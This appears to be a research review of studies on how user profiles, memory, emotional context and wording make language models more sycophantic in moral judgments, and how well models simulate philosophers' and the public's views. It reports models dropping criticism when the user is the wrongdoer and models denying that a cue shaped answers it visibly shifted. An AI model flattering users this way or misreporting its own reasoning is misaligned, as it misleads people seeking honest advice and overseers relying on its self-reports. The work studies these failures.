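Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found no overall shift in blame when models received a profile of the user. They used 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had blamed the poster in all 250 cases. Nine models responded to each post twice, once without a profile and once with a short invented one covering traits such as age, gender, education, employment and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers.

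If profiles made no difference, the answer written with the profile would win about 50% of the comparisons. It offered more emotional validation in 63.8% of them and hedged more in 68.3%. On responsibility, the figure was 50.3%, and none of the nine models differed significantly from 50%. The models were gentler towards users when given a profile, but blamed them about as much as they did without one.

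This is consistent with the results on occupations. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random and reported their average effect. If a profile of a conscientious retired man increased the blame and one of an impulsive student reduced it by the same amount, the average would still be 50%. Fourie and colleagues measured such differences between users. They compared each occupation with the average, so the shifts must cancel out. Profiles may therefore affect who gets blamed without changing the overall level of blame. None of the profiles mentioned an ethical view.

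The effect of a profile also depended on the kind of conversation. When users asked for personal advice, the answer with the profile was more accepting of the user's account of the problem in only 26.8% of comparisons, so models were more likely to question that account when they had a profile. In debates, the answer with the profile was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. When Kelley and Riedl tested one model, Qwen3 235B, the effect disappeared with neutral text in place of the profile but returned with a few demographic facts.

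### Memory and past conversations

Invented profiles may differ from what a chatbot learns from a real person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten scenarios adapted from Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

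| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

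The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, yet for three models they had a much larger effect than the conversations. One reason may be that the profile prompt also told the model to personalise its answer, so this condition changed the model's instructions as well as what it knew about the user. Long conversations can also have an effect that has nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic chats raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 9 points, nearly as much as the students' real conversations.

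Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain American policies, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Past conversations improved the match only when the model could accurately infer the student's views. The improvement was then about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This effect is closer to a conditional moral judgment than general leniency is, because the direction of the change depends on what the person believes.

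Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested memory systems with questions that invite the model to take the user's side in a moral or social dilemma. A score of 100 means the model completely resists. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with each of four memory systems. Qwen3-32B fell from 94.0 to between 49.8 and 60.2. The questions contained exaggerated claims based on each user's profile, so these results are probably close to the worst case. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text while it writes. The models gave remembered text more than twice as much attention as the question, after correcting for length, and the memory systems often retrieved memories unrelated to the question.

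Many such tests treat agreement as a fault even when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim didn't warrant it. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users on five subjects, including moral questions. They put claims that rest on faith or values in a separate category, so the grader didn't have to call a moral outlook true or false.

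Across 14 models, putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.87 points when a long conversation about mathematics and science separated it from the message.

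### Human preferences as a source of flattery

Companies train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people choose the answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three collections of such choices. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Many of the preferences for the more agreeable answer were reasonable, because the user's claim was correct.

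The collections differed more on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. People preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of an open website, while Community Alignment's judgments come from people recruited in five countries for research on differences in values. So whether preference data favors moral flattery seems to depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these collections, so their results don't show how much of the difference would carry over into a chatbot's answers.

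AI graders can also reward agreement by accident. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. They trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 values they had chosen as likely to cause this problem. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite.

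### Personalised advice over several days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the longest trial of personalised advice, measured how people responded to the models, not whether the models' moral verdicts changed. In the trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire for another, and no information about the participants for a third.

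Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice than the third group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations, but all three became more inclined to take it over the following days. On the first day, the group with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to summarise, so the instruction to personalise may explain its initial reluctance. Topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships often raise moral questions, and it would be useful to know whether two people with the same problem but different histories received different verdicts.

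Talking with a chatbot can change people's own moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. A control chatbot had no such effect, and participants didn't notice that the persuasive chatbot was trying to change their minds. A chatbot that always answered a utilitarian in utilitarian terms might entrench her view without anyone intending it, but neither of these experiments tested that.

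### When the asker is the person at fault

A chatbot may flatter users more when they ask about their own conduct than when they ask about a stranger's. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured flattery by comparing these two cases. They gave seven models 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and asked the models to comment on the narrator's actions. They then sent each post again as if the user had written it, with no further instruction.

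Models that had blamed the narrator often dropped the criticism when the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27.7% of these cases, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. The opposite change was rare. GPT-5 began to blame a narrator it had excused in 3.5% of cases, and Claude never did.

Information about the user's mood made the difference larger. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the rate of dropped criticism by an average of 12.9 points, and distress raised it by 10.3. A lonely person may need a gentler reply, but being lonely now doesn't affect whether she treated her sister badly last month. Compassion can't explain the whole effect, because joy also raised the rate, by 7.8 points.

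### Shifts caused by wording

Before attributing a changed verdict to what the model knows about the asker, researchers need to know how often verdicts change for no good reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this with four models and 2,939 posts from the same forum. The models divided the blame between the narrator and the other people in each post, and the researchers counted how often the models' verdicts changed.

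| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A small irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view or style | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Adding a trivial sentence changed the verdicts no more often than asking the same question again, but retelling the same events in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual language, changed about a quarter of them. Verdicts were especially unstable in cases where the model had originally blamed nobody. Models that reasoned at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed.

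Some of the criticism that Li and colleagues' models dropped may have disappeared because the prompts asked for an evaluation of the stranger but not of the user. In the last row of the table, van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instruction to judge but kept the posts the same, and the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Li and colleagues' results on mood avoid this problem because the user's message was the same with and without the information about her feelings.

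Fourie and colleagues asked for the rating with the same final question for every occupation, so the wording of that question can't explain differences in the ratings. But a judge's opening messages necessarily differ from a payday lender's, and the researchers accept that other phrasings would have produced different ratings. Using several scripts for each occupation would show how much of the difference comes from the occupation and how much from a particular script.

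Some changes to a case ought to affect the verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas that also use Gert's rules and added facts known to influence people. They spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. Most additions made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

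If answers to the law-breaking question differ by about 7 to 11 points between askers with two randomly chosen occupations, the asker's job may matter about as much as whether the victim is family. The comparison is rough because one experiment used wrongness ratings, the other used choices, and they tested different models. Even so, the result would be strange for a model that is supposed to respond to the moral features of a case.

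Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's judgments shifted most when the victim was someone close (12.2 points) and least when the good consequences were explicit (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to consequences. The models that agreed most with people about the original cases often weren't the ones whose judgments shifted most like people's. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model that judges the original cases as people do will also adapt to an asker as people do.

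### Stated preferences and opinions

A user can also tell the model her view directly. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups they would rather save from death, such as three young people or five old ones. They then added a sentence favouring one group and, in a separate run, changed it to favour the other. In one of the seven kinds of cue they tested, the user said which group she would personally prefer to save.

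Averaged over all seven kinds, a cue shifted the models' choices by 15.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers repeated the question without one. But 17.7% of the significant shifts were in the wrong direction, and the share was 75% for GPT-5.2 when it answered without reasoning. A test that checks only whether an answer changes would count those shifts as successful adaptation. Turning reasoning on tended to weaken the effect of the user's preferences and emotional appeals but strengthened the effect of examples of earlier choices.

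Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models about the cue. In 78% of the answers that had shifted the wrong way, the model identified the cue correctly but denied that it had made any difference. Fourie and colleagues similarly ended their conversations by asking whether the user's role had influenced the rating. A model's "no" is weak evidence that the role had no influence.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found that models adapt more to opinions close to their own. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, on 78 dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. Their running example is whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm. After a model answered, they presented it with an argument for a position one to six points away from its own.

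When the argument was for a position one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance on average. At four points or more, they moved only 7% to 24%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the suggested position in 157 trials. This pattern seems specific to moral questions. In a smaller test on factual questions, distance made no significant difference for three of four models, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move at all. Models were also more influenced by views presented as their own earlier answers.

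If models treat an asker's ethical theory in the same way, they will adapt least to the people whose views differ most from their default. A model that tends to favour keeping promises might shift its answer somewhat for a pluralist who thinks the food bank's need is slightly more important, but hardly at all for a strict utilitarian. This would protect the model against extreme demands but make it a poor guide to what utilitarianism implies.

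Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment that tells a current frontier model the asker is a utilitarian, a deontologist or a pluralist without also telling it to answer from that theory. In the experiments with stated opinions, the user gives the answer she favours, so the model can adapt by repeating it. If she said she was a utilitarian but gave no answer about the promise, the model would have to work out what the theory implies in her case, so such an experiment could distinguish respect for her framework from simple agreement.

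### Separating respect for a framework from flattery

Suppose the woman helped her neighbour on Saturday, although driving would have done far more good. She tells a chatbot that she is a utilitarian and asks whether she did the right thing. Under utilitarianism she did not, but a chatbot flattering her would say she did. If she had driven instead, the answer would be yes in both cases, so the reply wouldn't show whether the chatbot was applying her theory or flattering her.

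A single case isn't enough, because a model might answer no for some other reason, such as a tendency to favor food banks. The full test would include a deontologist and cover both possible choices for each asker. It would also include a version in which the same asker pastes in a colleague's account of making the same choice and asks about that. Her theory is still in the conversation, but flattery is much less likely. The table gives invented results for a model that applies the asker's theory but also flatters.

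| Asker | Act | Replies that approve when the asker did it | Replies that approve when her colleague did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Drove | 95% | 85% |
| Utilitarian | Helped the neighbour | 60% | 30% |
| Deontologist | Drove | 65% | 35% |
| Deontologist | Helped the neighbour | 95% | 90% |

For the colleague's acts, average approval is 87.5% when the asker's theory permits the act and 32.5% when it forbids it. This 55-point difference measures how closely the model follows the asker's theory. When the asker, rather than the colleague, did something the theory forbids, approval rises from 32.5% to 62.5%, and this 30-point increase measures flattery. The increase for permitted acts is only 7.5 points, partly because approval was already close to its maximum. A model that ignored the asker's theory would show no difference between permitted and forbidden acts. If it followed the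 theory without flattering the asker, its approval would be the same whether she or the colleague had acted.

This test is useful whether or not you think the asker's theory should affect the verdict. Someone who believes in a single moral truth may want the 55 points to be zero, and someone who wants advice to respect the asker's framework may not, but neither has a reason to want the extra 30 points of approval.

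The results on wording suggest that the asker's account and her colleague's should be the same first-person text, because retelling a story in the third person can change the verdict by itself. Both versions should also end with the same explicit question. The test needs a control that replaces the asker's theory with an irrelevant remark, such as "I'm a cyclist", and some cases with the stakes reversed.

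Researchers should score tone separately from the verdict, as Kelley and Riedl did. A reply can call the woman's choice kind and understandable and still say that, by her own standards, she should have driven. It would also help to ask the same model, in a new conversation, what utilitarianism implies about the case. If the model answers that she should have driven but tells the woman herself that she chose well, the difference can't be due to a failure to understand her theory.

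## Comparisons with the recorded judgments of the public and of philosophers

The experiments that describe the asker mostly lack human answers to compare with. Some researchers have instead started with recorded moral and philosophical judgments and checked whether models can reproduce them. Records from the public usually include little about each person's ethical view, so researchers can mainly use them to test whether a model matches the marginal distribution. Surveys of philosophers include more about each respondent, so researchers can also use them to test conditional distributions.

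### Everyday dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected posts from r/AmItheAsshole, where each comment gives a verdict and usually a reason. Models are trained on a great deal of this forum and might have memorised the verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's language. They then asked it three times whether the new version came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from there. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

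They asked ten models for a verdict and a short reason, repeating each question once for every human judgment. Their score was the difference between the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did. With two options, this equals the total variation distance.

| Source of the answers | Average difference from the public |
|---|---|
| o1, the best single model | 23 points |
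| GPT-4o-mini | 25 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 31 points |
| A panel that picks one of the ten models for each answer | 22 points |
| A guess of 50% for every dilemma | about 25 points |

The last row is a baseline that always guesses 50%. It misses by about 25 points on average because the dilemmas range evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity. Seven of the ten models did worse.

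However, the models erred most on different dilemmas than a guess of 50% would. When at least 90% of people agreed, the models came close to the human share, while the guess would miss by about 45 points. When people were almost evenly divided, the panel missed by about 30 points and the GPT models by about 34. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Someone who asks about a dilemma that divides the public would therefore tend to hear only one side, with no sign that the other is about as popular.

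Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender didn't help, since the average difference was still 27 to 29 points. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

### The values people mention

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons. A language model trained to pick out values in text found 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as the emotional well-being of a particular brother. An algorithm grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters, which five people then merged and corrected into a list of 60 values. Four of the five proposed the same final list.

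Nine of the ten values mentioned most often were the same for people and models. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People more often mentioned considerations such as inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children.

Some of this difference may come from writing style. Forum comments are informal and come from about 32 different people per dilemma, while the prompt called for a concise explanation from each model. The word "autonomy" in a model's explanation could express much the same idea as one person's "it's her house" and another's "you're allowed to say no". Still, the difference in variety was largest in the cases that divided people, because people drew on more values there while the models used a limited set. The models'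 verdicts were also furthest from people's in those cases.

### Dynamic Moral Profiling

To make the answers more varied, Russo and colleagues developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It gives the model a different set of values to reason from each time it answers. The method has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human reasons. This gives a set of overall shares, G₀.
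2. Estimate separate shares for each topic, because people appeal to different values in different kinds of dispute. The topic's shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating shares that add up to 1, written G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A larger α keeps every topic closer to the overall shares.
3. For a dilemma with N human judgments, draw N value profiles from the shares for its topic. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
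4. Put one profile in each of N prompts, ask for a verdict and a reason based on it, and count the verdicts.

The researchers set α to 10, which allows topics to differ considerably. Under this distribution, a value's share varies between topics with a standard deviation of √(g(1 − g)/(α + 1)), where g is its overall share. For a value with an overall share of 5%, that is about 6.6 percentage points.

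Suppose the dilemma is whether the woman may break her promise to her neighbour. One profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, respect 0.3 and harmony 0.2, and the model would probably tell her to keep her word. Another might give compassion 0.6, well-being 0.3 and care 0.1, which strengthens the case for driving for the food bank. With 32 such profiles, the model's answers should be divided more like the public's.

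The panel differed from the public by 22 points on average, and the method reduced this difference to 8. In the dilemmas with the least agreement, the difference fell from 31 points to 5. The ten values the models mentioned most fell from 81.6% of all mentions to 51.3%.

More random answers would improve the score in divided cases whatever values the profiles contained, since a guess of 50% also misses by only about 5 points there. But random answers would score badly in the clear cases, so randomness can't explain the overall result. The researchers also tried profiles made from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, such as care and loyalty. These varied from prompt to prompt in the same way but brought no improvement, which suggests that the improvement came from the more specific values.

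The size of the gain needs confirmation. If a perfect simulator gave 32 random answers to each dilemma, its results would differ from the human figures by about 8 points on average, and by about 10 points in evenly divided cases, through chance alone. A difference of 5 points in those cases is smaller than a perfect simulator would normally achieve. The researchers also calculated the value shares from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas they tested on. A test on new dilemmas would show how much this matters.

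Each prompt asks for a conditional moral judgment, because it tells the model which values to apply. But Russo and colleagues compared only the pooled verdicts with the public's. They didn't check whether commenters who appealed to compassion reached the same verdicts as the model did when told to value compassion. If the model were too lenient with that profile and too strict with a profile of honesty, the errors could cancel out in the pooled results. The method also has limited use for giving advice, since a user normally sees one reply, not 32. The researchers suggest putting several perspectives into a single answer, an approach called Overton pluralism.

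### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's verdicts closely without giving the same reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions. Three people and seven models judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For the cases about everyday wrongs and about excuses, people and models could also choose from ten moral principles adapted from a modern version of Ross's duties.

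In one case about excuses, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the reply, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of the time), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

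When people cited a principle in the cases about excuses, they chose keeping promises most often, at 26.9%. The models chose it much less often and cited harm, respect and justice more. In the food bank case, a model that tells the woman to keep her word because breaking it would be disrespectful might change its answer if the neighbour is easy-going and wouldn't feel slighted, whereas someone who thinks a promise counts in itself would not change theirs. If their verdicts on the original case were similar, a researcher would have to change the case to see this difference.

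The evidence for a difference in reasons comes more from the overall pattern than from individual cases, because people didn't agree much with one another either. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. For the excuses, the average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. Two leading models overlapped more with each other, at 0.478. So a model agrees with a given person almost as much as another person would, but the models all favor similar principles.

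The human answers came from a pool of only five people with broadly Central European backgrounds, so one or two who cared especially about promises could have shifted the figures. Answers to the toll-booth case may also reflect different readings of the form, because stealing a car is morally wrong as well as irrelevant to the toll. A model's stated reason isn't necessarily what produced its verdict.

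### What philosophers have put on record

Neither of these comparisons sorts people by ethical theory. Philosophers are easier to sort because many have stated their theoretical commitments in the PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed in 2020. Of those who answered the question on ethics, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), and 37% virtue ethics. Some chose more than one. Moral pluralism wasn't an option, but 31 people wrote it in.

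These commitments don't determine a philosopher's verdicts on particular cases. The survey also asked whether one ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below. Of the respondents, 532 favoured consequentialism but only 382 said "push". Even if all 382 were consequentialists, at least 150 consequentialists didn't endorse pushing, though the simplest version of their theory recommends it.

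Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models can simulate individual philosophers. They told seven models to answer questions as each of 277 philosophers with public profiles. The prompt gave the philosopher's university, doctorate, areas of specialization and areas of interest. It didn't give the philosopher's views, such as deontology or theism, so the models had to infer them from the philosopher's career. The researchers then compared the models' answers with the philosophers' own public answers.

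They coded each answer as 0 for rejecting a view, 0.25 for leaning against it, 0.5 for being agnostic, 0.75 for leaning towards it and 1 for accepting it. The variance on a question is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if half accept and half reject. The table gives the average variance per question and the strongest correlation between anything in the profile and any philosophical view.

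| Respondents | Average variance | Strongest correlation with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| The 277 real philosophers | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after extra training | 0.028 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.66 |

The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. Their standard deviation was typically about one step of the scale, compared with about two thirds of a step for GPT-5.1. Shi and Haupt give a larger ratio on their project page, 1.8 to 3.6. The ratios probably differ because, for the many questions with several options, the paper analyses the option with the most variance and the project page uses the one with the most responses.

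The models' errors were largest on questions where personal conviction matters. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.11 for whether other beings have minds, 0.40 for capital punishment and 0.45 for arguments for God's existence. An error of 0.40 is more than one and a half steps between answer options, enough to turn "lean towards" into "lean against" on many answers.

### Philosophers as their specialisms

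In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between professional background and a philosophical view was 0.29. The models' strongest correlations were two to three times as high. GPT-5.1's answers had a correlation of 0.93 between specializing in the philosophy of biology and holding the "biological view" of personal identity, which is roughly that a person survives as long as her body stays alive. The survey found no significant link between the two, and the model most likely associated them because their names are similar. Several models similarly linked specialists in logic with logicism, the view that mathematics reduces to logic. Mistral 7B's answers had a correlation of 0.76 between specializing in normative ethics and being a consequentialist, though many ethicists are deontologists or virtue ethicists.

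Comparing 0.93 with 0.29 overstates the difference, because extreme correlations are more likely in small samples. The strongest correlation among the 277 real philosophers was 0.57. Their average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.099, higher than any model's. But only about 53 of them answered a typical question, and with so few answers chance alone produces an average of about 0.11. The models gave more answers, so chance accounts for less of their average.

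Specialists in ancient philosophy are a clearer case. One survey question is whether practical reason, which we use to decide what to do, is best understood along the lines of Aristotle, Hume or Kant. In the full survey, these specialists were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to choose Aristotle. About 39% of all respondents chose him, which means roughly 63% of the specialists and 37% of the others did. More than a third of the specialists therefore evidently study Aristotle's period without adopting his view.

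In the models' answers, the average gap was 68.9 points, more than two and a half times the real gap. A gap that large means that, on average, the models gave the view to at least 68.9% of the specialists and at most 31.1% of the others. Among the 277 real philosophers the gap was only 1.9 points, but fewer than five of them specialized in ancient philosophy, so that figure is very weak evidence. Shi and Haupt list the link as a possible spurious effect, but it is better described as an exaggeration, because the full survey found a sizeable link.

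Some of the models' inferences are more accurate. In the full survey, 77.8% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. GPT-5.1 also linked this specialism with theism, with a correlation of 0.88, and Shi and Haupt count this as a match. The model is right that a specialist is probably a theist, but its correlation is too high. With the survey's percentages, the correlation for yes-or-no answers can't exceed about 0.61, whatever the sizes of the two groups. To reach 0.88, a model has to make nearly all the specialists theists and nearly everyone else a non-theist. It therefore misses many of the specialists who aren't theists and many of the philosophers in other fields who are.

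### How much the setting explains

To measure the models' knowledge without random variation, Shi and Haupt ran them at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. But this setting alone can produce both of their main results.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two views of practical reason, and that a model has correctly learned that 63% of specialists in ancient philosophy and 37% of other philosophers hold the Aristotelian one. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it gives the Aristotelian answer for every specialist and for no one else. This removes all disagreement within each group and widens the gap between the groups from 26 points to 100. Sampling at temperature 1 would reproduce the real shares. Russo and colleagues found that every model they tested came closer to the public at temperature 1 than at temperature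 zero. Temperature explains GPT-5.1's result for the philosophy of biology less well, because the real groups barely differ on that question.

The profiles also leave out most of what makes philosophers disagree. In the full survey, no single item of professional background explained more than about 8% of the variation on any question (a correlation of 0.29). The best guesses from the profiles should therefore be similar for most philosophers. These guesses would be good predictions about individuals, but together they would show less disagreement than the profession actually has.

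Another difficulty is that the 277 philosophers gave only 19% of the possible answers, mostly because people skip questions outside their field. Shi and Haupt compared how views on different questions go together in models and in people, and found only weak agreement, with a correlation of at most 0.16 between the two sets of relationships. But if philosophers had skipped questions at random, only about ten would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations based on ten people are very unreliable, so even a perfect simulation would have scored poorly.

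The researchers also argue that the models' disagreements vary along fewer dimensions than the philosophers'. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding a few underlying tendencies that explain many answers. The six main components explained 28% to 34% of the variation in the models and 22.4% among the 277 philosophers. In the full survey, though, the first two components explained 21.1%, and four more explained at least 2% each, for a total of at least 29%. By that comparison, the models' answers have about as many dimensions as the profession's. The components do differ in content, since Claude's main one concerned consciousness and arguments for God, while the philosophers' combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind.

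### Training on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B with 3,434 survey answers from 226 philosophers. They paired each answer with its opposite, such as "accept" with "reject", and trained the model to prefer the philosopher's answer, a method called direct preference optimization. After training, the distribution of the strengths of relationships between the model's answers was closer to the distribution among people, with the KL divergence between the two falling by 60%. The typical error on questions of applied ethics also fell, from 0.54 to 0.25.

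But the answers became more alike. Average variance dropped from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers. The researchers mention several possible causes, including too few examples and the training method itself, which rewards the model for finding the best answer for each person. If 70% of philosophers with similar profiles accept a view, a model that always prefers "accept" will be right in 70% of the pairs, and nothing in the training teaches it to give the other answer 30% of the time.

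### A more favourable result

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about scientific realism from 0 to 100. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as each of the 535 people. For physicists, the prompt described their field, experience and kind of research. For philosophers, it named their position in the debate, which is similar to telling a model that someone is a utilitarian.

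The simulated averages were close to the real ones, with a mean difference per statement of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers, though the difference was over 20 points for some statements. GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano gave nearly the same result for physicists. As in the real data, the simulated physicists were more inclined towards realism than the simulated philosophers of science, but the gap was 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

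This is compatible with Shi and Haupt's findings because a simulation can match a group's average and still understate how much its members differ. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's simulation did both. The standard deviation of the real ratings was larger than that of the simulated ratings, by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The simulated ratings mostly clustered around a middle value, while the real ones were spread across the scale or concentrated at one end.

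In one experiment, the simulated physicists and philosophers of science were too similar, while in the other, the simulated specialists in ancient philosophy were too different from their colleagues. The questions may explain this, because a specialism whose name resembles one of the answers gives a model an easy cue, whereas being a physicist gives no such cue about whether electrons are useful fictions. Temperature zero would also have widened gaps in one experiment, so it isn't safe to conclude that models always exaggerate differences or always narrow them.

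The simulated respondents were also more coherent than the real ones. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera scored how consistently each respondent favoured one side of the debate, on a scale from 0 to 50. Simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real ones, and simulated philosophers 5.0 points higher. The researchers provocatively suggest that this might make machines the better philosophers. Coherence may be a virtue in a philosopher, but the extra coherence makes the simulation less accurate.

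A direct test for ethics would be to tell a model which theory a philosopher holds and compare the model's verdicts with those of real philosophers who hold it. The PhilPapers data are well suited to this, because everyone who completed the survey received both the question on ethical theories and the footbridge question.

### Giving simulated people stable differences

Simulations of voters also show excessive coherence, and Bang, Kim and Min (2026) propose a remedy in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people in three American surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation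 as it does among real people. The two open models' answers were drawn at random from their probabilities, so the problem isn't just an effect of temperature zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three, had the most exaggerated figures, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Common remedies are to raise the temperature or tell the model to be less stereotypical, but these weaken the correlations by making each simulated person's answers erratic. In one survey, real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases. With these remedies, people simulated by Qwen, one of the open models, switched sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Real people differ from their party in lasting ways, so a good simulation must vary views between people without making each person change their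 mind at random.

Bang and colleagues start by drawing lasting traits at random for each simulated person and adding them to the prompt. The traits are the person's level of interest in politics, the importance they attach to six broad values, and how far their opinion on each issue departs from that of people who share their general politics. Simulated people with little interest in politics depart from those shared opinions most often, and those with a strong interest never do. This follows research on voters, which finds that mainly the politically engaged have consistent ideologies.

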